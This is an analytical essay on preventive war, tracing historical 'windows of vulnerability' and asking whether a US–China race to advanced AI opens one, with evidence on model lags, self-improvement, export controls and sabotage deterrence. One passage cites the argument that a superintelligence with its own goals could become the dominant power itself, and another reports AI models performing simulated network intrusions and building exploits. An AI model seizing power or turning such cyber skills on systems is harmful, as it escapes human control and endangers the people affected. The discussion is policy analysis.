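A rival can gain a great deal without overtaking anyone. In *Lost in transition*, Lebow and Valentino (2009) found that complete power transitions, in which one leading state passes another, are "remarkably rare". They also found little support for the theory that such transitions cause major wars. They measured actual power by multiplying each state's economic output by its population.

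Their measure often disagreed with what people believed at the time. Lebow, in *The Past and Future of War*, reports that it ranks Russia as the leading power from the early 1700s until the United States passed it in 1895. Contemporaries thought France was the strongest state at first, and Britain for much of the rest of the period. The measure also shows China overtaking the United States in the 1980s, which suggests that it gives population too much weight.

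*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) likewise calls large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". This supports Van Evera if a window requires a shift that large. But several attackers in the table feared something narrower, such as a railway, a shipment of tanks or a reactor, which could matter in a war without changing either state's economic ranking.

Statistical studies of pairs of states have reached different conclusions. Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, examined two types of pair and found that the preventive motive was often present when states fought but had no consistent effect on the probability of war. Both findings would hold if, for example, power were shifting in 60 per cent of the pairs that went to war and in 60 per cent of those that stayed at peace. The motive would then be common before wars but would not help predict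 which pairs would fight.

Lemke's test also measures actual shifts in power. Levy thinks such studies should replace a single index of national power with separate measures of armies, economies and populations. Even those measures would miss the sudden shifts that worried leaders in 1904, 1914, 1956 and 1981.

Bell and Johnson's *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) tried to approximate what leaders expected. It used a statistical model to forecast how strong each state in a pair would become, and used the forecast to estimate each state's chance of winning a future war. When one state's chance rose, the other became more likely to attack it. The model estimates what a well-informed observer could have expected, not what leaders believed or how power later shifted.

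A model with no information about leaders' fears can help predict their attacks. It should not be able to do so if leaders had simply invented those fears, so the finding suggests that the fears at least partly followed a predictable trend. Many individual leaders could still have been mistaken, since a tendency across many pairs of states is weak evidence about any one pair.

### Why states started wars

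Lebow approached the question by studying why the attackers fought. His sample is 94 wars since 1648 that each killed more than a thousand people and involved at least one great or rising power. He assigned 107 motives to the states that started these wars, based on documents and historians' accounts.

| Motive | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Standing (rank and honour among states) | 62 | 58% |
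| Security | 19 | 18% |
| Revenge, usually for lost territory | 11 | 10% |
| Material interest | 8 | 7% |
| Other | 7 | 7% |

The motives are Lebow's reading of what leaders perceived and wanted, and he did not measure decline. He puts preventive wars under security, along with preemptive wars and wars to protect a regime, so fear of decline accounts for at most 18 per cent of motives in his coding.

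The result depends heavily on how Lebow codes motives. He gives the attackers of 1914 both a standing and a security motive, although he thinks standing mattered more. He codes Hitler's wars as "other" because he considers them beyond rational explanation. Moving all seven "other" motives to security would raise security's share to only 24 per cent. The unclear line between security and standing is a more serious problem. Lebow codes Japan's attack in 1941 as motivated by security, but Tojo's fear that Japan would become a third-class nation could count as either.

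Lebow also finds that dominant powers began 21 wars, none of them against a rising power. This is weaker evidence against preventive war than it sounds, because he reserves "rising power" for states that still want recognition as great powers. Russia already had that recognition in 1914, so Germany's attack on it could not count as an attack on a rising power.

His figures do provide a standard for judging how preventive wars turned out. In wars of every kind, attackers won 46 and lost 45. Seven of the attacks in the table were or became full wars before 2025, and by the same test of military victory, the attacker won three and lost four. Attackers seem to face poor odds whatever their motive, and these seven cases, though too few to settle much, give no reason to think that states fighting from fear of decline do worse than others.

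### Selection, reverse effects and pretexts

Three problems would remain even if historians agreed on every entry in the table. The first is selection bias, because the famous cases are mostly wars, and states that exaggerate a danger are more likely to fight. Suppose 100 states face a rising rival, and 60 judge its rise correctly while 40 exaggerate it. If 10 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second attack, accurate forecasts lead to six wars and exaggerated ones to twelve. Two-thirds of the wars then involve an exaggerated forecast, even though most of the states judged correctly.

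The four cases in which states waited reduce this selection bias only slightly. They are also famous, because officials seriously discussed an attack or because later generations wished there had been one. The cases still exclude states that saw a rival rise and never considered fighting, which was largely true of Britain when the United States overtook it. MacDonald and Parent avoid much of the problem by selecting cases of decline. Lebow's sample contains only wars, and he acknowledges that it leaves out the ones that never happened.

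War also changes the trend historians want to judge. A Washington Monthly (2016) article that uses Lebow's data argues that wars cause power transitions rather than result from them. Russia's collapse in 1917, for instance, followed nearly three years of fighting, so it is very little evidence of how strong Russia would have been that year at peace.

War can itself cause decline, which can distort a statistical sample. MacDonald and Parent count a state as a declining power even if it lost its economic rank because of a war. Some of the one to four wars that broke out near a change of rank may have caused the decline, in which case decline led to war even less often than their figures suggest. A warning can also change the trend without a war, as the American review NSC-68 did by helping bring about rearmament.

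The third problem is that leaders may misrepresent their motives. A leader who cites a closing window only to win support for a war has not misjudged his state's decline, and counting his claim as a false window treats dishonesty as error. Leaders can also hide a preventive motive. Levy notes that a government may provoke its rival into moving first, to shift the blame and keep support at home. A historian who relied on public statements would leave such a war off a list of preventive wars.

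Private papers help show whether leaders believed their own forecasts, since leaders have less to gain by exaggerating to colleagues who already agree with them. A more revealing test is whether policy changed when the forecast did. By that test, Japan's leaders in 1941, who set their deadline by their oil stocks, look more sincere than the American leaders of 2003, who kept to their timetable whatever the weapons inspectors reported.

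### How the standard changes the count

The share of windows that were false depends heavily on what "false" means. The next table applies three standards to eight of the nine attacks. It leaves out Iran, where too much is still unknown, and the cases in which states waited, because nobody can say whether a war that never happened would have been worth fighting.

| A window is false if | Clearly false | Disputed | Share of eight |
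|---|---|---|---|
| There was no decline | Iraq 2003 | Germany 1914 | 13–25% |
| Decline was absent or slower than believed | Israel 1956, Israel 1981, Iraq 2003 | Germany 1914 | 38–50% |
| War did not pay | Germany 1914, Germany 1939–40, Germany 1941, Japan 1941, Iraq 2003 | Israel 1956, Israel 1981 | 63–88% |

The lower figure in each range includes only the clear cases, and the higher one also includes the disputed ones. A strict reader could also add Japan in 1904 to the second row, because the main Russian fleet arrived later than Japan had feared.

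Copeland's claim that declining powers read the trend correctly looks strong by the first standard, and Van Evera's claim that real windows are rare looks strong by the last. By the second standard, which tests the leaders' forecasts most directly, the leaders were wrong in somewhat less than half the cases.

These figures could change a good deal if some leaders used decline as a pretext. If Bush wanted the Iraq war for other reasons, and Hitler had other reasons for both of his attacks, only five of the eight attacks remain. Decline was not clearly absent in any of the five. Israel's attacks of 1956 and 1981 clearly answered a decline that was slower than Israel believed, and the attacks by Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 clearly did not benefit the attacker. The second and third standards would then each give 40 per cent, not counting disputed cases.

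## The claim that advanced AI opens such a window

Some researchers and officials think the United States and China face a window over advanced AI. They have two kinds of system in mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks, and a few experts think it has already arrived. Superintelligence would be far more capable than any person. American companies are currently ahead by some months, and the argument is about what would follow if such a lead became decisive. It has five steps:

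1. One state gets much more capable AI before its rival does.
2. Its lead grows, or at least lasts.
3. The lead gives it military or economic dominance.
4. It uses that dominance to subdue the rival or dictate terms.
5. The rival therefore has to act before the lead becomes decisive.

The fifth step follows only if the other four are all true. If each of the four had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be 24 per cent. Suppose domination would be as bad as a nuclear war. Even an attack certain to prevent domination would then make sense only if it carried less than a 24 per cent risk of nuclear war.

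### Whether a lead would last and what it would be worth

The usual reason for expecting a lead to grow is that AI could take over AI research. Each system would help to build a better one, and a rival that still relied on people would fall further behind. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, sets out this argument and the main reply, that a follower could copy or steal the leader's models. Even with stolen models, China might struggle to compete because it has less computing power. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes temporary first-mover gains from advantages that reinforce themselves, and only the second kind would support the claim.

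The benefits of an early lead may also come slowly. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that the benefits of AGI would build up over years, while accidents and disruption reduced them. Suppose the leader gets AGI two years before the follower and gains 10 units of benefit a year from it, but loses 6 to accidents. The follower gains the same 10 a year but loses only 3. The follower's total overtakes the leader's less than five years after the leader's breakthrough, provided the leader can't use its two-year head start to stop the follower.

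Whether advanced AI could open such a window depends largely on nuclear weapons. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find a rival's submarines and mobile missiles, or build an impenetrable missile defence. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), James Fearon doubts this because he expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, a state that lost the AI race could fall far behind economically and still be too dangerous to conquer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that losing the race would be much less frightening if AI gave the winner no decisive advantage.

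The fourth step is Fearon's commitment problem in an extreme form. The United States could promise not to overthrow the Chinese government, but once it was dominant nobody could enforce the promise. Delaney considers a remedy in which the United States would build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but he doubts that it would accept so strict a limit. He also notes that a dominant state might leave its rival alone because subduing it would still be expensive.

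### The leader's fear and the follower's fear

The follower fears being shut out, so it has a reason to attack before the leader's AI becomes decisive. The leader fears losing its lead, so it has a reason to attack between its own breakthrough and the follower's. These two windows differ in attacker, timing and target, though people often treat them as one and call it "the AI window".

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) considers three scenarios for preventive war. It concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

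The closest precedent for the leading state's position is the American atomic monopoly after 1945. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union, but American planners doubted that their bombs could defeat it. A state that believed AGI had made it safe from retaliation would be more tempted to attack, so the third step also matters for the leading state's fear.

An American think tank, the Center for a New American Security, has already raised the possibility of such an attack. In its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes asks American agencies to study how they might stop China from reaching AGI first if China made a surprise breakthrough. His options include diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, and he wants planners to weigh the risk of general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst, replied that bombing data centres over what China might do with them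 later would be "the height of recklessness".

### What would make a preventive attack likelier

Burdette and Demelash's framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430* from the version RAND published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

| Variable | Leaders are more likely to attack if they believe that |
|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | AGI will bring a large, rapid and lasting change |
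| How well preventive action would work | An attack would stop the rival's programme or delay it for long enough |
| What preventive action would cost | The rival would not escalate to a general war |
| Whether conflict is inevitable | The rival will attack, or make excessive demands, once it is stronger |

These are close to Levy's four expectations of 1987 and cover most of the five questions, but they omit the fourth, whether the state caused the shift itself. That is a serious gap here, because Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence but warn that it may start if it becomes convinced that the United States is doing so. American leaders would then face a Chinese programme that their own had provoked.

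All four variables concern what leaders believe, so a government could attack over a window that doesn't exist. In the RAND analysis, the risk is highest when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the first state to get AGI will stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, leaders will feel they have time to catch up. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sees a dilemma, because telling leaders how powerful AI may become could also make them more willing to attack.

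RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about the size and timing of the danger might strengthen the pressure for preventive action, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks. Rendall and colleagues expect most policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself, and that a government might then accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962.

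Powell's condition for war helps explain why open war is unlikely even if the shift is enormous. If war would permanently destroy half of the prize, the shift in a patient state's chances of winning would have to exceed 100 percentage points to meet the condition, which is impossible. A deliberate general war between nuclear powers therefore makes sense only to leaders who expect it to stay limited, or who think peace would be far worse than the model allows. Sabotage is more tempting because an attacker can hope it will not lead to war.

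### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that the follower's fear could keep the peace. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with cyberattacks on the computers that train the AI and go as far as missile strikes on data centres. Because every state expects this, the threat should deter them all from trying.

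Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, taking the United States as the leader, and puts his own odds on each.

| Claim | His estimate | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China will expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% | Its nuclear weapons may still protect it |
| If so, China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage | 60% | It will fear escalation |
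| If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | 60% | It may think China is bluffing |
| All three | About 25% | |

Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Delaney's survey includes the replies that advanced computing is concentrated in relatively few places and that a threat can deter even if nobody knows exactly what would trigger it. These replies are fairly convincing for cyberattacks, which states already carry out against one another, but much less so for missile strikes.

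Mazarr's comparison with nuclear deterrence is harder to answer. The Cold War balance rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, so neither had to strike first. Sabotage of an AI programme has to come before the rival succeeds, and a government that waits for certainty may be too late. A government that acts sooner would be relying on the kind of intelligence that failed in Iraq in 2003, about a programme that could change much faster than Iraq's.

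Two proposals from RAND researchers rely on resilience instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Mazarr would add formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI programmes, and better intelligence about those programmes.

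Keeping sabotage possible and building resilience call for opposite policies. According to Delaney, anyone who wants sabotage to remain possible should build data centres in remote places and leave them somewhat open to foreign spies. A supporter of resilience would disperse and harden them. An attack becomes less useful once that work is finished, but a state that is behind in AI and relies on sabotage as its last defence might want to strike before then. Hardening could therefore open a short window of its own, as Russia's railway building did for Japan in 1904.

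### What governments and companies have said

American officials have often described AI as a contest with a winner. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his promise that the United States will keep leading China. In May 2026 Anthropic published an essay titled "2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership", which the blog post *Science Fiction Double Feature* (2026) discusses. That August Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said it was important to take actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

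In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more careful case for keeping a lead. He argued that a country well ahead could use some of its lead to make AI safe, and could then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed China would not start a preventive war in the meantime. If they are right, the lead he wanted for safety could provoke such a war.

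Others want to slow AI development. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of pacing it, and the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. Before the two presidents met that month, Stokes expected no breakthrough on the main questions of AI governance. The American government has also loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, so its policy has been less single-minded than the speeches suggest.

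Chinese leaders seem to see the contest differently. According to Mazarr, most reports of official thinking agree that Chinese experts don't expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. They see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. The bank JPMorganChase contrasts an American bet on the most capable systems with a Chinese bet on adoption, scale and the use of AI in physical industries. Delaney writes that more of China's influential figures doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence.

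These are Western accounts of Chinese opinion, and Chinese officials may be more worried in private than in public. If the accounts are right, the follower doesn't yet have the fear that the sabotage proposal depends on. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher whom Rendall and colleagues quote, goes further, saying people associated with the United States have constructed almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from lighter regulation and know more about AI than the officials they advise. Van Evera suspected armed forces of spreading fear of windows for much the same reasons.

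### How AI differs from the earlier cases

Governments controlled the armies, fleets and reactors in the historical cases, but private companies build the most advanced AI. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), CNAS expects commercial incentives to shape how AI develops and spreads. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. If a company speeds up to beat an American competitor, Chinese leaders may think it is acting for the American government. A promise of restraint from the American government would also mean little unless the companies kept to it.

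A government may learn of a breakthrough from a company. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants first heard that China was planning a $200 billion effort to reach AGI within a year. They then heard that an American company was claiming to have reached AGI and wanted government support. The participants spent much of their effort working out how the government could understand what was happening in either country.

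Japan in 1904 and Germany in 1914 were watching railways and armies that would take years to finish. Delaney thinks that if a takeoff, in which AI rapidly improves itself, lasted months to years, China would probably have time to notice and respond, but a faster one might catch it unawares. Even a slower takeoff would leave far less time to check intelligence than Japan or Germany had, so Van Evera's warning that windows cause haste would apply more strongly.

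The military effect is also mostly a forecast. Planners in 1904 knew what a battleship could do, and by 1949 atomic bombs had been used in war, but no great power has used superintelligence against another. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could study the same systems and each conclude that it would win.

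The winner might also lose control of what it had built. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence with its own goals could become the dominant power itself. A follower could then have reason to fear the leader's project even if it trusted the leader completely. But the project would also endanger the leader, whereas Russia's railways and Egypt's tanks did not endanger their owners. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the race and finds that adding shared risks of this kind could create conditions for the rivals to cooperate.

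## What evidence would show that an AI window is genuine

A government that fears an AI window can test much of the case for it before acting. The five questions apply as they do to past wars, but answering whether power is shifting as far and as fast as leaders believe takes two tests. The first is whether a lead in AI will last or grow, and the second is whether it will produce military power.

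| Test | Evidence for the claim | Evidence against it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | The follower's lag grows on the same tests, model after model | The lag stays level or shrinks | Independent testers |
| Lock-in | Each better model speeds up research more than the last, and rivals can't copy the gains | The speed-up fades, or rivals keep pace | AI companies, with outside auditors |
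| Conversion | Forces with better AI beat capable opponents in realistic exercises | Defences adapt, or soldiers can't put the AI to use | Armed forces |
| Intent | The leader plans in private to coerce its rival | The leader accepts limits that its rival can verify | Intelligence agencies |
| Cause | The rival was making the same effort before the state's policy began | The rival's effort grew in response to the policy | Anyone who can see the rival's budgets |
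| Remedy | Action would delay the rival for years | The rival would recover within months | Engineers and intelligence agencies |

Public evidence is fairly good on the trend, patchy on lock-in and export controls, and very thin on military effects and intentions.

### Whether the gap is changing

The frontier lag is how long one country's or group's best AI models trail the best models anywhere on the same tests. Epoch AI, a research group, collects its estimates of how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones in *Open-weight models*. Chinese companies make most of the leading open models, so these estimates are a rough guide to how far China trails. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking skills.

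The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares American and Chinese models directly. It has evaluated models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek's V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026).

| Tester | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, open and closed models | 3 months |
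| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, open and closed models | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking, open and closed models | 6–7 months |
| UK AISI | Most of 2025 | Hacking, open and closed models | 6–10 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, two Chinese open models and closed models | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Five fields, Chinese and American models | 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Four fields, Chinese and American models | About 6 months |

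The estimates differ partly because they are based on different tests. V4 Pro was about two months behind American models on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance, included some that are not public, and found a lag of eight months. V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on a public mathematics contest, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

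Private tests are usually better evidence, because public questions may have appeared in a model's training data. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. It adds that some companies hosting open models may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap.

The safest way to find a trend is to compare each tester's figures only with its own earlier ones. The general lag measured by Epoch AI grew by a month, while the lag on hacking measured by UK AISI shrank. The lag measured by CAISI also shrank, but its July tests left out abstract reasoning, on which DeepSeek had done badly. A follower's lag also grows by a month every month until it releases a new model, so two measurements can differ just because of their dates. Overall, the lag appears to be several months,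 with no clear trend.

Open models may be starting to fall further behind American models in hacking. UK AISI warned that it couldn't tell from its July figures whether open models would match the large jump that American models had made in April. Epoch AI's October figure, a lag of six to seven months, could be an early sign that they haven't, although it comes from different tests.

The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a much larger change. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese model scored only 3 per cent below the best American one on a public test called LiveBench, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. But scores bunch together as models approach the maximum, even if the trailing model stays the same number of months behind. DeepSeek's latest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. If the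 maximum is 100, the gap looks larger when measured by mistakes, because DeepSeek's model lost about 14 per cent more marks than Anthropic's.

If, for example, capability doubles every four months and the follower stays four months behind, the leader is always twice as capable. The follower isn't in relative decline, so no window is opening.

| Capability doubles every | Follower's lag | Leader's advantage |
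|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 2 times |
| 4 months | 8 months | 4 times |
| 4 months | 2 months | 1.4 times |
| 2 months | 4 months | 4 times |

If the pace of progress is constant, a window opens or closes only when the lag changes. In the last row, the lag stays at four months, but the leader's advantage doubles because progress has sped up. A steady lag would also be dangerous if a single advance let the leader disarm its rival within those four months. Measuring the lag can't rule that out, because the danger depends on what the advance could do in a war.

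### Whether a lead would feed on itself

Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when this loop would become strong enough for progress to keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power.

They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's general index. On their estimates, the loop works like this:

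1. Algorithms that are 1 per cent more efficient raise a model's score by about 0.065 points.
2. The better model adds something to the research effort, because it helps with the work.
3. In the long run, 1 per cent more research effort makes algorithms about 1 per cent more efficient.

The loop therefore sustains itself if 0.065 points of capability add at least 1 per cent to research effort, or about 15 per cent per point.

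The second step is the hardest to measure. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the scores of Anthropic's Claude models rose by 16 points. Anthropic's staff said in a survey that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded. That is well short of the threshold of 15 per cent, which would have produced about a ninefold gain.

The economists think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, since people tend to be poor judges of their own productivity. But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers, so the latest models may add more. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced AI, two of the economists call the paper's calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

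The companies' own figures show that they are relying on AI much more:

- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.
- Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.
- Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the code that each engineer added per day at roughly eight times its 2024 level, according to Cunningham and colleagues.
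- In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for its 2025 models.

Most of these figures measure how much the companies use AI rather than how much it speeds up their research. A share can rise 100-fold and still be small if it started tiny, and extra code may not lead to better models. The comparison of research decisions is more relevant, but Anthropic ran it on its own model.

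Bottlenecks could also stop an acceleration soon after it starts. Suppose training a model has two stages that each need 50 units of computing power, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training becomes only about twice as efficient. Researchers may have to wait for experiments that need scarce chips. AI may also become very good at tasks that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, while improving much more slowly at messier ones, which would include much military work.

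Even a lasting acceleration would lock in a lead only if rivals could not copy the results. So far they seem to have kept pace, since the measured lag stayed at several months while American companies' use of AI in research grew enormously. That could change quickly if the loop passed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in skill could then become large differences in power.

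The companies could settle much of this by publishing more data. The economists ask for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, the share of research spending that goes to each input, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. A randomised trial that gave some research teams a better model than others would be even more useful, because it would measure how much each increase in capability speeds up the work.

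### Whether better AI brings military power

Israel's planners knew roughly how many tanks Egypt had bought in 1955 but misjudged how soon Egyptian crews could use them. Like a count of tanks, an AI benchmark score doesn't measure how well an army can use what it has.

Hacking tests are the closest public evidence of military effect. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the best American models. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained the highest level of control, but leading American models did in about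 half the cases.

These differences in skill are large, but the simulated network had no defenders, its designers had built in a route for the attacker, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. An armed force would defend its networks and change them after the first attack.

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. So a model six or seven months behind the leader can already do serious harm, but this doesn't show that a lead of that length would win a war.

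The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) devotes an annex of its report on Chinese AI to Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the Chinese army's Cyberspace Force. Ties between an AI company and an army can show that the army wants to use AI, but not how much stronger AI would make it.

Better evidence would come from exercises between a force with the latest AI and an otherwise similar opponent with models from six months earlier. The opponent would have to be free to adapt, and independent referees would have to record failures as well as successes. The most important test is whether AI could find nearly all of a rival's submarines and mobile missiles. Armed forces would probably keep such results secret, but outsiders might still notice if a nuclear power suddenly changed how it hid its missiles.

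### Whether the leader would exploit its lead

A test of AI models can't show what a government would do with them. The most useful evidence would be an action that a leader planning coercion would take and a peaceful leader would not. Speeches about winning are weak evidence because a peaceful leader might give them too. Japan's leaders relied on similarly weak evidence in 1941, when they decided in advance that an American refusal of their terms would prove hostile intent.

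A leading state's response to proposed limits would be more informative. Suppose the United States and China could verify a ban on using AI to disable each other's nuclear forces. If the leading state had no plans to do this, it would give up little by agreeing. A refusal would therefore suggest that it had such plans, but wouldn't prove it, because the state might doubt that its rival would comply.

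Public evidence about American intentions is ambiguous. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Dario Amodei's argument that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down for safety. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. To outsiders, a state that wants the largest possible lead for safety looks much like one that wants to dominate its rivals. Chinese officials would need evidence from private papers, budgets or military plans to tell the two apart.

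### Whether export controls slowed China or spurred it

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. If the controls slowed China's progress in AI, they helped open the window of vulnerability that Chinese leaders may fear. They could also have pushed China to build its own chip industry faster, which may later open the window that American leaders fear.

80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that Chinese models are about six and a half months behind, even though the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing power doubles about every seven months. A 16-fold difference is four doublings, or about 28 months of growth, so if computing power alone determined capability, China might be more than two years behind.

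That calculation is crude, because much of the computing power in both countries goes to serving customers rather than training new models. But China seems to be making up most of the difference in other ways. Its companies have found efficient methods, and 80,000 Hours argues that they also depend heavily on American help.

One form of help is distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a better one. The House Homeland Security Committee finds that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. The committee is campaigning for measures against Chinese models, so its finding needs independent support. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did much worse at hacking than expected from its general results. Copying alone can keep a follower close behind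 the leader but can't put it ahead. If distillation matters as much as the committee believes, American leaders have less reason to fear falling behind.

There is some evidence that the controls also changed what Chinese companies do. DW reports that they responded by concentrating on open models built with "good enough" technology. The Bloomberg analyst quoted in The Business Times attributes China's gains partly to researchers who learned to get more out of Chinese hardware. But China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, so American controls can't have started that effort.

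The best way to separate the two effects would be to compare Chinese companies' budgets and plans just before and after each change in the controls. If spending on Chinese chips jumped after each tightening and slowed after each loosening, the controls were probably spurring the effort. If it rose steadily throughout, China would probably have built the industry anyway.

### How much time action would buy

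Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects recent American export controls and a crackdown on distillation to work, at least for a while, and reports that they could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. If capability doubles every four months, as in the earlier example, a nine-month lag would make the leader about 4.8 times as capable, compared with about 3.1 times for a lag of six and a half months. The gain would shrink again if China found other ways to train its models or built enough good chips of its own.

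The follower might gain even less from sabotage. Suppose China is four months behind and stops the leading American projects for six months. If China makes progress independently, it ends up two months ahead. If it learns mainly by copying American models, it catches up at best and then slows down, because it has nothing new to copy.

After sabotage, the American companies would still have their researchers and methods, much as Iraq kept its scientists after the 1981 raid. How soon they recovered would depend on their backups and spare computing power, which outsiders know little about. To justify sabotage, China would need evidence that recovery would take much longer than six months, and that the United States would not respond by attacking Chinese projects or treating AI as a wartime programme.

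### Checks on those who make the claim

A forecast should be specific enough to be proved wrong. The claim that a country is losing the AI race is too vague to test, but a forecast that Chinese models will lead on CAISI's tests by December 2027 can be checked. Some forecasters already meet this standard. Cunningham and colleagues cite Jack Clark's estimate of a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. They also cite a 2025 METR survey on whether the growth rate of a common measure of AI progress would triple by 2029. AI experts put the chance at 20 per cent, and forecasters with strong track records put it at 8 per cent.

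These forecasts cover the speed of progress but not which country would benefit. An official who warns of a window should also forecast the lag between countries on a named set of tests, and state what measured lag would change the government's policy.

Governments should also record dissent, including in the version they publish, which American officials failed to do over Iraq's aluminium tubes. Assessments of AI often conflict. On 17 July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models in the evaluator Arena's rankings for one kind of coding. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published their finding that Kimi K3 was far behind at hacking. Both results may be right, but an official who read only the Axios headline would have been badly misled.

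Qian observes that Chinese models have consistently trailed in tests over the past year, while people have kept saying China is catching up. She thinks they often mistake China's ambitions for achievements. A country can narrow a gap and still be behind, but her point is a good reason to ask which measure a claim refers to.

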